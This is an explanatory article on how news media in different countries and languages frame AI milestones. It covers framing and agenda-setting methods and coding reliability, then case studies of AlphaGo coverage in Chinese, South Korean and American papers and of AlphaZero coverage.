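# How news media in different countries and languages frame AI milestones

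## What news framing is and how it is compared across languages

News framing is the choice of which aspects of a story to stress, what to present as the problem, and whom to hold responsible. Even journalists who try to be neutral frame their stories, because no article can include everything. Artificial intelligence is a good subject for comparing framing across countries because newsrooms everywhere learn of its milestones within days. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Journalists have covered such events as feats of engineering, national contests, products, threats and problems for schools. Researchers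 have counted these choices in several languages, though the reliability of the counts depends on the methods used. Piper and Pearman have asked whether concern about AI is more common in North American news than in news elsewhere.

### Frames

Most researchers start from the definition in *Framing* (1993), by the American communication scholar Robert Entman. Entman says writers frame a subject when they select certain aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. Their selection can promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or several of these. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

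In an invented example, a Chinese company announces that its model, Lumen, has outscored every human candidate on a medical licensing exam, and three editors each write a headline about it.

| Headline | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China's Lumen aces doctors' exam as US labs slip behind" | A lost national lead | Slow American labs | Spend more, move faster |
| "AI outscores new doctors, but who checks its advice?" | Unsafe advice to patients | A company ahead of its regulators | Trials and rules |
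| "Village clinics could soon have a top-scoring doctor on call" | Too few doctors | Doctors prefer cities | Buy the software |

All three use the same exam score, and none is false. Each makes only a faint moral judgement, which is normal. Entman noted that a frame need not perform all four functions.

The best-known evidence that wording can change people's choices comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. When they described the safe option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same option as letting 400 people die, 22 percent did. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational frame analysis revisited* that these two wordings were logically equivalent, whereas journalists mostly frame by emphasis,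 bringing in different facts. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

### What a metaphor does

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and a single metaphor in a headline can convey most of a frame. When a headline calls AI development a "race", readers imagine competitors, a finishing line and a winner. Stopping to test a system then looks like losing, and cooperating with a competitor looks absurd.

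"Alien" suits a game program that plays moves no person would play. But the word also suggests that the program's motives are unknown and that nobody on Earth built it, which leaves out the engineers and company who could be held responsible. "Teacher" casts people as pupils, so a defeat by the program becomes a lesson and the sensible response is to study its moves. The word is also an anthropomorphism, a description of a machine as if it had human thoughts, intentions or feelings, since teachers mean to teach and a game program does not.

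The same metaphor can be positive or negative depending on context. "Race" can sound cheerful in a country that expects to win. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026), a study of British news, quotes a journalist who called big data "the new oil" to stress that unrefined data, like crude oil, is not much use. Someone who saw only the phrase would probably have classified it as praise.

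### Agenda-setting

Framing is how journalists tell a story, while agenda-setting is the idea that the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important the public and politicians think it is. All three Lumen headlines would push AI up the agenda, whichever frame became dominant.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study of agenda-setting in 1972. *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) recounts that they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign what the government should concentrate on. They also measured the space, time and prominence that the voters' newspapers, magazines and television news gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly.

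A match like that cannot show that the news influenced its audience, because editors may follow their audience or one event may drive both. According to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, the many follow-up studies left researchers divided over the direction of cause and even over whether anyone had demonstrated an effect. McCombs is more confident in a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, pointing to more than 300 studies, some of them laboratory experiments, with most correlations at 0.5 or above.

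That overview also describes an exception to agenda-setting. In a mayoral election in Taipei, voters' images of the candidates matched the descriptions in two newspapers (median correlation 0.68) but not those on the three television stations, which the government and ruling party dominated. McCombs concluded that agenda-setting needs reasonably free media and politics, so anyone who applies it to mainland China has to justify doing so.

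### The steps of a comparison

Researchers begin by choosing outlets, and this choice probably affects the result more than any other. Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, started from about two million English and German articles and drew a sample within each language, outlet and month, so that no single paper or busy news week would dominate. Ideally the articles also cover the same event, because this makes differences in framing easier to see. Vallejo, Baldwin and Frermann (2023), in *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis*, reviewed 63 papers on framing and media bias and found only one that compared articles on the same event. Such comparisons are easier for AI milestones than for most subjects, because each milestone has a name and a date.

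The next step is a keyword search in a news archive. Graves-Sandriman searched British newspapers for "generative AI" and two variants in the headline or opening, got 320 hits, and kept 240 after removing duplicates. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant articles. Kunjar and colleagues collected American articles containing "mpox" or "monkeypox" and found that only 64 percent were about the epidemic. Graves-Sandriman, who counted words within articles, did not count a word where the journalist had negated it, questioned it, used it in another sense or quoted it as part of a product's name.

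The researchers then code the texts, sorting them into defined categories by fixed rules. At least two people normally code some of the same articles separately, and the team checks how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is, because most frames are absent from most articles and two people who keep answering "no" will often agree. Statisticians therefore use scores on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kunjar's two coders agreed on 86 percent of their first-round decisions about frames, but their score was 0.57. They talked through their disagreements, coded again and reached 0.84.

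Scores above roughly 0.6 or 0.67 count as acceptable, and many published studies score lower. *A Study on Scaling Up Multilingual News Framing Analysis* (Akter and Anastasopoulos, 2024) cites scores of 0.08 and 0.20 for two topics in the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of American articles that many researchers use to train software to detect frames.

Last, the team compares the percentage of each country's articles that use a frame, since raw counts would mostly reflect how much each paper prints. Many studies compare sentiment, or whether a text's tone is positive, neutral or negative, in the same way. Entman disliked simply adding up positive and negative remarks, because this gives a negative aside in the twentieth paragraph the same weight as a negative headline.

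### Three ways to code

In **hand coding**, people read each text and answer set questions about it. For *Clash of the models* (2026), for example, coders decided whether each of 2,959 paragraphs presented a person or group as responsible for a problem or able to solve it. Good readers catch sarcasm and implication, but the work is slow, and Vallejo and colleagues estimate that the typical hand-collected set in social science has well under 100 articles. Coders can also be biased toward the frames they expect to find. In studies that compare languages, few coders read both, say, Korean and Spanish, so each language usually has its own team. High agreement within each team doesn't show that the teams apply a rule the same way.

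**Topic models** are statistical methods that group words which occur together and estimate how much of each text belongs to each group. They can process every article in an archive without a predefined list of categories. But they produce lists of words, and a topic is not a frame. A cluster of "jobs", "workers" and "automation" could come from articles that predict mass layoffs or from articles that mock the prediction. When Kunjar and colleagues ran a topic model on 2,224 articles, its topics overlapped with four of the seven frames that human readers had identified. Graves-Sandriman complains that several published framing studies present topics as frames.

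Researchers can use **language models as coders** by giving a model such as Claude or GPT the coding rules and asking it for labels. In Kunjar's test, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model working without training examples, scored 0.63 against the human standard, better than every smaller or open model tested but well below the second-round coders. Its scores varied widely, from 0.95 on a frame about racial disparities, which has a distinctive vocabulary, to 0.51 on one about global relations, which set international cooperation against national interest. Human coders also struggled with the global relations frame, scoring 0.39 before discussion and 0.71 after. That frame is the closest in the study to the AI race frame in news coverage, so it is worth checking the agreement score behind any count of race frames.

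Using language models to measure framing is also circular, because framing can affect their judgments. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study built on 63,926 Chinese headlines, found that a headline's framing shifted how misleading or severe four model families judged the news to be.

Some researchers compare articles without using a list of frames. *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame* provides 26,555 pairs of articles in ten languages, with ratings of how alike the articles in each pair are. Ratings like these can show which countries cover the world in similar ways, but someone still has to read the articles to find out how they are similar.

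### The Chinese news framing dataset

The main test of automatic frame coding in Chinese comes from *A Dataset for Analysing News Framing in Chinese Media* (Cook, Mu and colleagues, 2025). The team hired six native speakers, students at the University of Sheffield, to label 353 articles with 14 general frames such as economy, morality, and security and defence. Two students read each article, a senior annotator settled disagreements, and the team replaced the labels of the least reliable student. Agreement between the students was 0.465, below the recommended 0.667 but above the 0.342 for the multilingual dataset on which the team modelled its own.

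Cook and colleagues then compared two kinds of software on 70 of the articles using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the software finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.560 with instructions alone. XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.719 after training on the Chinese articles and 0.753 after training on those plus articles in six European languages. It scored 0.584 with the European articles alone, so the Chinese examples helped more than the European ones.

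GPT-4o found many of the right frames but added too many others, labelling articles with themes they mentioned only in passing. The small model's lead may also be partly an artefact, because it had learned the habits of the annotators who set the correct answers. Newer models may do better, but in a 2026 study of English and German news, Mahmoud and colleagues again found that models trained on the task clearly beat models given only instructions.

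Over-labelling distorts comparisons between languages more than comparisons within one. Suppose a fifth of articles in both English and Chinese carry a threat frame, and a model finds 90 percent of them in each language. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the English articles without the frame and 20 percent of the Chinese ones, it will report the frame in 22 percent of English articles and 34 percent of Chinese articles, a twelve-point gap caused entirely by labelling errors.

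### Errors that recur

Equivalent keywords in different languages do not always find equivalent coverage. In South Korean news, "AI" is also the usual abbreviation for avian influenza. Chinese journalists often write "large model" where English ones write "AI", so a search for the Chinese term for artificial intelligence can miss their articles. Vocabulary also changes over time. Graves-Sandriman's search for "generative AI" found no British article before 13 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out, although British papers had already covered ChatGPT. Machine translation only partly solves these problems, because a translated American article is still about America and translation quality varies by language. Bilingual reviewers for Akter and Anastasopoulos rated translations from English at 77 out of 100 for Hindi and 47 for Nepali.

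A few outlets can make up a large share of a news sample. The Daily Mail supplied 24 percent of the English articles that Mahmoud and colleagues extracted. Balanced sampling cut its share to 11 percent, but the team also favoured opinion pieces, which raised Forbes's share to 22 percent. They balanced the Chinese dataset by theme, not by outlet, and 123 of its 353 articles came from two US-based outlets with ties to the Falun Gong movement, which Beijing bans.

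China Daily and Global Times publish in English mainly for readers abroad, and both are in Mahmoud's English sample. Including them does no harm in a study of language, but it would in a study of what Chinese readers see. It would also be a mistake to treat Cook's 353 Chinese-language articles as "the Chinese press", because only 58 come from outlets based in China. Most of the rest come from foreign broadcasters, agencies and newspapers such as Voice of America, Reuters and Radio France Internationale.

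**Significance tests on huge samples.** If 50 percent of AI articles in one country and 51 percent in another are negative, the difference is not statistically significant in a standard test on 500 articles from each, because a gap that size would turn up by chance about three times in four. With 50,000 articles from each, the same gap is significant, since it would turn up by chance only about once in 600 times, but it is no more interesting. The test also assumes that every label is correct and that the articles are independent, which they aren't when fifty papers print the same agency report. The size of a gap therefore matters more than its significance, and a gap smaller than the coders' error rate is not worth explaining.

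## AlphaGo in the American, Chinese and South Korean press, 2016 to 2017

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, and a stronger version beat a Chinese champion in Wuzhen in May 2017. An American company owned the program, Lee was South Korean, and Go was invented in China, so each country's newspapers had a different stake in the results.

### Seoul and Wuzhen

Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in Seoul, had been the most dominant professional of the previous decade, according to Lynn, a Korea specialist at the University of British Columbia. The Zhengzhou Evening News (2016), a city paper in central China, recounted the five games for its sports readers. Lee resigned the first three, on 9, 10 and 12 March. In the fourth, he played a clever wedge at move 78, AlphaGo's play deteriorated, and he won. AlphaGo won the fifth on 15 March, and the match 4 to 1.

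The Zhengzhou paper also quoted both sides. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, celebrated the first win by comparing it to a moon landing. After the third game, Lee said he hoped his defeat was not humanity's loss to artificial intelligence. State television's main evening bulletin was more blunt that night, reporting that humans had now definitely lost.

Around New Year 2017, an anonymous online player with the username Master beat the best professionals in East Asia at fast games. Master turned out to be a new version of AlphaGo, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2017) put its tally at 60 wins. Three of those wins were against Ke Jie, the 19-year-old world number one, as Sixth Tone, an English-language site run from Shanghai, reported in *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). The headline refers to the first game in Wuzhen, on 23 May, which Ke lost by the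 smallest possible margin. He lost the second on 25 May and the third on 27 May. Reuters reported the third loss in *Google's AlphaGo beats Chinese Go master with third straight win* (2017).

### Why Go means more in East Asia

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The Chinese have played Go for at least 2,500 years. In The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, a Guardian reporter listed it among the four arts a Chinese gentleman had to master, along with calligraphy, painting and a stringed instrument, and wrote that top players in Korea are celebrities. Lynn noted that professionals from China, South Korea and Japan have had an international league since 1989, and South Korea has television channels devoted to the game. Go never found a mass audience outside East Asia.

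In *Matching wits*, a column for China Daily, Zhou (2016) recalls that most Chinese people probably paid little attention when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because few of them played Western chess. Americans remembered that match as the major machine victory, but the one that shook Chinese viewers was AlphaGo's at Go, a game most Americans had never played.

Go attracted computer scientists because it has so many possible moves. A chess player has about 35 at each turn and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. AlphaGo's engineers addressed this with one neural network that judged positions and another that proposed moves. They trained the networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself. Most experts had expected a program of that strength to be about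 ten years away.

### Was the Chinese press calmer?

Researchers who analysed American and Chinese newspaper coverage of the Seoul match found that the Chinese press was more likely to frame AlphaGo as non-threatening. They attributed this to cultural differences and to different understandings of Go. A few Chinese articles expressing fear can't refute a difference in likelihood, but Chinese texts from the time help to show what "non-threatening" covers and give some reason to doubt the cultural explanation.

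From the first game, Chinese journalists reassured readers that a win for AlphaGo would also be a win for people. Zhang (2016), in *人机大战，一场没有“输家”的对弈* ("Man against machine, a match with no losers"), told readers of Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, that a victory for the program would be a leap for human intelligence because people had built it. Another reporter on the same page gathered comments from scientists under a headline that translates as "If the machine wins, people win". Beijing News, a city daily, wrote the same day that humans were the winners whatever the score. It added that people had to prepare for a future that AI might dominate, a passage that China Daily carried for foreign readers in *Are we prepared for the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2016). A week later, China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016) called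 fears of enslavement unnecessary, "at least for the time being". Zhu (2016), writing for the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix, quoted a remark that people have always built tools better than themselves at something, and so freed themselves for harder problems.

Chinese internet users began to call AlphaGo "Alpha Dog" because "Go" sounds like *gou*, the Chinese word for dog, and newspapers took up the name. On 10 March Science and Technology Daily still called the program "Alpha Weiqi", after the Chinese name of the game. By 16 March it had switched to Alpha Dog and ran the headline "Let Alpha Dog run a bit faster" over a story about computer chips. British sub-editors also made puns, and the British Go Association's list of media mentions, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, contains five headlines built on "All systems Go". The Chinese pun probably affected the story more, since a dog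 is tame and has an owner.

Zhou, the China Daily columnist, found the pun about the only fun in "an otherwise grim scenario for the human species". The phrase is not strong evidence of Chinese alarm, because he went on to say that science fiction films had long since prepared him for the defeat, that computers have the advantage in anything with fixed rules, and that it was time to move on.

An essayist in the Shanghai paper Wenhui Daily wrote that people had treated AlphaGo the way an old empire treats a young invader. The essayist was mocking Chinese spectators, including professionals, who had jeered at AlphaGo's moves during the first game and then, just as thoughtlessly, bowed down to it. Out of context, the image is easy to misread as a threatened China facing a foreign machine. The essayist rather admired the program. It reminded them of the old Japanese masters, who had days to think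 about a game and looked for the best move, whereas young Chinese and Korean professionals waited for an exhausted opponent to slip. The essay's title, which means "A classical victory", refers to a human victory.

Other Chinese writers really were worried. Qu Jian, a Science and Technology Daily reporter, wrote of a heavy heart after the first game and demanded that politicians, lawyers and sociologists draw a red line for AI, warning that the gentle robot of the film *Bicentennial Man* might otherwise become the Terminator. On 16 March, the day after the match ended, Qu argued that Go was a closed system with rules, while human society was the most complex open situation of all, and that civilisation would be finished if machines ever tried to run society. Qu concluded that the people who had set machines on this road owed it to their descendants to map the route and write the traffic rules.

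In *围棋“人机大战”的启示* ("Lessons of the Go match between man and machine"), an editorial for the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, the neurobiologist Yang (2016) called AI a devil out of Pandora's box, though a very charming one that would certainly serve people. Yang expected intelligent robots to become members of society in some sense, and wanted scientists to start working on ways to limit any harmful tendencies. Yang concluded that readers had no need to panic but should put on their armour. A news item in the same journal, *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016) ("Man-machine match stirs up the AI debate again"), described Go as the last fortress of human intelligence and reported that worry soon followed the program's success.

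Yang's editorial is hard to code as threatening or non-threatening, and several of the reassuring texts are just as mixed. Beijing News declared humans the winners and told them to prepare for AI's dominance. A naval expert told Science and Technology Daily on 10 March that AI could not replace the human brain, then insisted that officers keep a veto over autonomous weapons because a civilian might suddenly appear next to a target.

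The two Science and Technology Daily pages of 10 and 16 March carry eleven articles. Only two call for general limits on AI, and Qu wrote both. That fits the finding that the Chinese press leaned towards reassurance, though two pages of one newspaper are limited evidence. The worried writers drew heavily on Western material: Hollywood films, Pandora, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and a warning from Stephen Hawking.

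### Culture or policy

The texts give the cultural explanation some support. Wang (2016), in *围棋的美丽新世界* ("The beautiful new world of Go"), a report for the state news agency Xinhua that Science and Technology Daily printed on 16 March, distinguished Go as technique from Go as a path of self-cultivation. On this view, Go is about far more than winning, so a machine's victory takes little away from it. Wang compared AlphaGo to a secret martial arts manual from a famous kung fu novel. Today's masters might look like bunglers beside it, but the next great master would surely emerge now that there was a new manual to study. Wang was also proud that engineers had chosen a Chinese invention as their challenge. An American essay, the University of Chicago Divinity School's *AlphaGo's Victory Over Korean Go-Master Showcases Western vs. Neo-Confucian Values*, offers a similar account, in which East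 Asians play to cultivate their character and not to show off their skill.

Yet Wang complained that Go schools had stopped teaching this and instead drilled children to win, and the Wenhui essayist thought the same of young professionals. Both believed the ideal was dying out. The anthropologist Marc Moskowitz, whom the USC US-China Institute cites, accepts Go as a cultural metaphor in China but is reluctant to treat it as a literal guide to Chinese strategy, as a popular theory does.

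A bigger problem is that researchers could also have cited the importance of Go if they had found the Chinese press more alarmed than the American press. If the game matters more in China, a defeat should hurt more there, and Zhou did call Lee's loss "a big blow" to anyone who saw Go as the last barrier.

Policy may explain the Chinese coverage as much as culture does. A longer Xinhua article on China's chances in the international contest over AI ran next to Wang's piece on 16 March. Its reporters conceded that North America and Western Europe led, but listed Chinese advantages including huge amounts of data, strong demand and government support. China's cabinet had named AI as a priority in July 2015, and the draft of the new five-year plan mentioned the term for the first time. The reporters hoped that China could "overtake on the bend", a driving metaphor for catching up while the leader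 slows down. The chip story on that page was about the same contest. AlphaGo needed about 170 graphics processors and 1,200 ordinary ones, enough to fill a room, and Chinese scientists said that chips of their own design would fit the whole system into a small box.

By January 2017, Chinese reports routinely linked the program to China's own AI industry. Fu and colleagues opened a Xinhua article with Master's 60 wins, then asked where Chinese AI was heading and forecast a market worth 100 billion yuan by 2018. The government had just decided to promote AI, which gave its newspapers a reason to present the industry as an opportunity, whatever their readers thought of Go. Taiwanese newspapers could help separate this explanation from the cultural one, because they share the Go tradition but are not subject to party censorship. If they were as calm as the mainland press, culture would look like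 the better explanation.

The physicist Gleiser (2016), in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, a post for a blog of the American broadcaster NPR, complained of "near-apocalyptic hubris" everywhere in the news, but his example is British and only reports the score. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* was a guest post that called the achievement narrow, though its author expected machines to replace people in any well-defined task. The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo's win could mean* (2016) was hopeful about people and machines working together, since AlphaGo had pushed Lee to a move that admirers called "God's touch". None of these three American pieces is alarmist, and two argue against alarm. This suggests that their writers had seen a lot of it, but opinion pieces are not a representative sample of news coverage.

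British headlines varied more. The Sunday Times announced a "robot takeover", and the Observer called for new ethics. The Evening Standard took the same approach as the Chinese chip story, praising its own city with the headline "All systems Go as London leads the world in artificial intelligence".

### A match that China could not watch

Zhou wrote that all the major Chinese online platforms streamed Lee's games live with commentary in 2016, and Google put the Chinese online audience at 60 million. Hardly anyone in China could watch the 2017 match live, even though it featured a Chinese player and took place in eastern China, with the Chinese Go Association and a provincial sports bureau as co-hosts.

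The best evidence for a ban comes from Quartz, an American business site, which spoke to three Chinese journalists. All three had received oral orders not to broadcast the match live. One was also told not to mention Google's name, while another could name the company but not write about its products. A video editor in Shanghai had to call back staff who were already in Wuzhen when the order arrived on 19 May. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017), an Agence France-Presse report, quoted a written notice circulating online that banned live text, photographs and video. Nobody could identify the notice's source, so it is weaker evidence than the journalists' accounts. Some Chinese sites got round the order by copying each move onto their own board.

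Reporters disagreed about how much ordinary coverage remained. Mcdonald (2017), writing for the Associated Press in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, found only brief reports in newspapers and on websites after the first game, none of which mentioned Google, and nothing on television. Two days later, a Reuters story carried by Fortune (2017) said that local news outlets and social media had reported the match widely. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because an editor could obey the orders, which concerned live coverage and the name Google, and still report that Ke had lost.

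The restrictions had little visible effect on Chinese outlets' English-language coverage. Sixth Tone credited "Google DeepMind" directly under its headline on the first day. Caixin's *Language Brouhaha Overshadows Champ's Loss to Machine at Game of Go* (2017), on the English site of a Beijing business magazine, described AlphaGo as Google-backed. A researcher who sampled only this coverage would have missed the pressure on journalists who wrote in Chinese.

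The Guardian's reporter thought the government feared that a crushing defeat for Ke would hurt national pride. Chinese internet users suspected the reason was the government's long quarrel with Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over hacking and censorship, and whose logo was visible in the live pictures. Mcdonald considered the motive unclear. The Google explanation fits the details better, because officials trying to protect national pride had no need to forbid the company's name and would hardly have let papers report the loss. Both motives may have played a part, since a Chinese champion was losing to an American company at a Chinese game. The New York Times, in an excerpt on the American Go Association's site, observed that officials cut the streams while official media went on promoting AI.

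National pride surfaced after the second game. A reporter from CGTN, the state's English-language news channel, asked Ke several questions in English. Ke responded by asking whether the reporter was Chinese or foreign, and said that a Chinese reporter should question a Chinese player in Chinese. CGTN apologised, which China's official broadcasters rarely do, and its apology began by asking for forgiveness three times. Caixin's reporter thought a lofty debate about humans and machines had given way to nationalism. But the thousands of comments below the apology were much milder. Most were about small points, such as how the interpreter might have coped better, and some excused Ke, saying he was upset.

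Ke himself described AlphaGo in terms that made losing to it no disgrace. After the first game, he said it had played like a human in 2016 but now played like a "god of Go". He planned to treat it as a teacher from then on. Western newspapers printed the "god" remark as readily as Chinese ones did, so we can learn little about either press from it.

### The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea

Lee's first defeat took place in Seoul, where Science and Technology Daily's correspondent described a hotel lobby full of people, a press room with reporters from nearly a hundred outlets, and the leaders of the ruling and opposition parties among the guests. Local Go professionals had told interviewers that they all wanted Lee to win, and one still predicted a 5 to 0 victory for him on live television as he was losing the first game. The science minister joked that the three great events since the Big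 Bang were the formation of the universe, the birth of humans and the appearance of AI. The ministry had opened a website on AI to make use of the attention.

Koreans soon called the experience the "AlphaGo shock". Maeng (2018), in the conference paper *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, traces how the phrase became attached to another, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which the World Economic Forum had launched shortly before the match. Maeng argues that the vagueness of both phrases was useful because experts, journalists and others could mean different things by them and still appear to agree that the country needed to do something about AI. Foreign publications also covered the shock. New Scientist reported that Google's victory was stoking fear in South Korea, and a Nature headline linked the shock to a new $860 million government fund for AI.

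Korean newspapers covered AI more broadly in the following months than the word "shock" implies. For *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, Lee (2017) collected 525 articles published from January 2016 to June 2017 in the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the left-leaning Hankyoreh. Lee sorted the 1,210 messages in them into 7 major categories and 62 smaller ones. The AlphaGo match is one of the major categories, alongside AI research, areas of application, companies, the AI era, disputed issues and other topics.

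Lee singled out two sets of problems. The first was job losses and harm from errors or misuse, which society had to address before AI could be safe and useful. The second was what role people would have left and how schools should change to prepare them. American newspapers were printing similar worries. But Lee sorted messages by subject, and a message about jobs could express hope for new ones or regret for lost ones, so the study is better evidence of what the two newspapers covered than of how they framed it.

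### Five years of headlines

Park, Kim and Kim (2022), in *언론은 인공지능(AI)을 어떻게 다루는가?* ("How do the media deal with AI?"), compared South Korean and American newspaper headlines. They collected every headline containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from six papers in each country, from March 2016 to February 2021. After removing duplicates and articles about avian influenza, they had 11,116 Korean headlines and 6,179 American ones. They counted words, ran a topic model, and then mapped which words occurred together. The table shows the six most frequent words in each country, excluding the search terms, in mentions per 100 headlines.

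| Rank | South Korea | Per 100 headlines | United States | Per 100 headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baduk (Go) | 5.6 | China | 6.1 |
| 2 | Samsung | 4.9 | Google | 5.5 |
| 3 | Technology | 4.9 | Facebook | 3.9 |
| 4 | Era | 4.6 | Robot | 3.7 |
| 5 | Robot | 4.4 | Trump | 3.3 |
| 6 | Service | 4.1 | Technology | 2.8 |

The Korean topics were mostly about building and selling products such as chatbots, smart speakers and digital platforms, and about training specialists. Park and colleagues found so many product names and phrases like "industry first" that they accused Korean dailies of running advertisements as news. The American topics included disinformation, the future of jobs and a struggle with China for technological dominance. The leading words in the topic about China included "war", "battle" and "security". American headlines thus framed AI as a race with China years before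 DeepSeek's model caused concern.

Park and colleagues concluded that South Korea had still not got over AlphaGo, but the evidence is weaker than the top rank of "baduk" (Go) among headline words suggests. Only 769 of the Korean headlines, 7 percent, date from 2016. In the topic that the team named "AlphaGo match", the name of a securities firm's tournament has about twice the weight of "AlphaGo", and "open" and "commentary" also rank high, all words typical of tournament reports. "Baduk" has only 75 more mentions than "Samsung", and a regular Go column about computer tournaments could produce that many in a few months.

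The choice of newspapers is a bigger problem. The New York Times supplies 4,093 of the 6,179 American headlines, or 66 percent, seven times as many as the next paper. Maeil Business, a business daily, supplies 4,504 of the 11,116 Korean headlines, or 41 percent. Business dailies routinely cover product launches, so the contrast between promotional Korean coverage and anxious American coverage may largely reflect differences between these two newspapers.

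The team picked two American papers each from the left, the centre and the right for political balance, but 75 percent of the headlines in the resulting corpus came from the two left-leaning papers and 12 percent from the two right-leaning ones. The search terms may have added to this imbalance, because the team looked for "A.I.", as the New York Times spells it, while most American papers write "AI". If the database treated the spellings as different words, the search would have missed many headlines from the other five papers. A count that gave every newspaper equal weight would show how much of the national difference remains.

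In the study's Korean headlines, "robot" occurred with words such as "household", "make" and "technology", while in the American ones it occurred with "job", "killer", "automation" and "coming". Park and colleagues took this to mean that the American press cast robots as the killers of human jobs. Some headlines surely did, but "killer robots" is also the usual nickname for autonomous weapons, and a network of headline words doesn't show whether a story was about layoffs or a proposed arms ban.

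## AlphaZero in the English, Spanish and Chinese press, 2017 to 2018

In December 2017, six months after Ke Jie lost in Wuzhen, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules and from games against itself. DeepMind tested it against other programs, so no national champion lost, and no television channel showed the games. Most reporters therefore focused on how fast it had learned.

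Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AlphaZero coverage across languages. Masters of Media's *Framing AlphaZero*, on a University of Amsterdam blog, comes closest by title, but it is an essay and doesn't count articles. This section therefore relies on a handful of articles, a few written years after the event. Reading them closely can show which words and metaphors were in use, but not how common any of them was in a country's press.

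### How AlphaZero learned

The original AlphaGo was trained on human games before it played against itself. According to a New Yorker article that the 1990 Institute (2019) reposted, its engineers came to regard this human knowledge as a crutch. They removed it in AlphaGo Zero, which they presented in October 2017. According to the Chinese Wikipedia article *AlphaGo Zero*, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. For comparison, the engineers also trained a copy on human games. It learned faster at first but ended up weaker.

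AlphaZero applied the same approach to other games. Silver (2018) set out the method in *Science*. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores continuations, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable and that lead to good positions. At first the network's outputs are random and the play is poor. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the results of the games and its probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred. The better network then improves the search, which produces better games to train on.

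The AlphaGo Zero team had still used one trick specific to Go. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, so the team could treat each position as eight. AlphaZero did not use this trick, which fails in chess because pawns only move forward. The textbook *Learning to Play (2026)* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Until then, the best chess and shogi programs had depended on techniques that experts built for each game.

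AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of the time, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. The preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), also reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million.

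### Four hours

The Guardian put the speed in its headline, *AlphaZero AI beats champion chess program after teaching itself in four hours*. Its reporter wrote that the program took four hours "to learn the rules", which is wrong and understates the achievement. AlphaZero had the rules from the start and took four hours to get from random moves to Stockfish's level. It trained for nine hours in total.

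The four-hour figure was accurate but misleading about how much AlphaZero had practiced. The Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had worked on IBM's Deep Blue, objected to it in *AlphaZero, Machines or Gods?*, a long article for chess players. Illescas (2018) pointed out that Google's enormous computing power had let AlphaZero play 44 million games against itself in that time. The big database that chess professionals used held barely 7 million games, about 200,000 between masters.

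Reporters used the four-hour figure anyway, because they could compare it with the age of the game. Telos, the magazine of the Spanish telephone company Telefónica's foundation, wrote that AlphaZero had travelled through humanity's whole history in chess in four hours. Illescas quoted the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that people had been playing for 600 years and that the comparison was "scary". Two months earlier, Liao (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero Beats Its Forerunner in 100 Bouts of Go* for Yicai Global, the English edition of a Chinese business outlet, had similarly contrasted several million games of self-play with the thousands of years that people had needed. The Argentine daily La Nación was still telling the story this way years later in *La inteligencia artificial y el ajedrez* ("Artificial intelligence and chess"), where AlphaZero learns to play one morning and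 then plays thousands of games.

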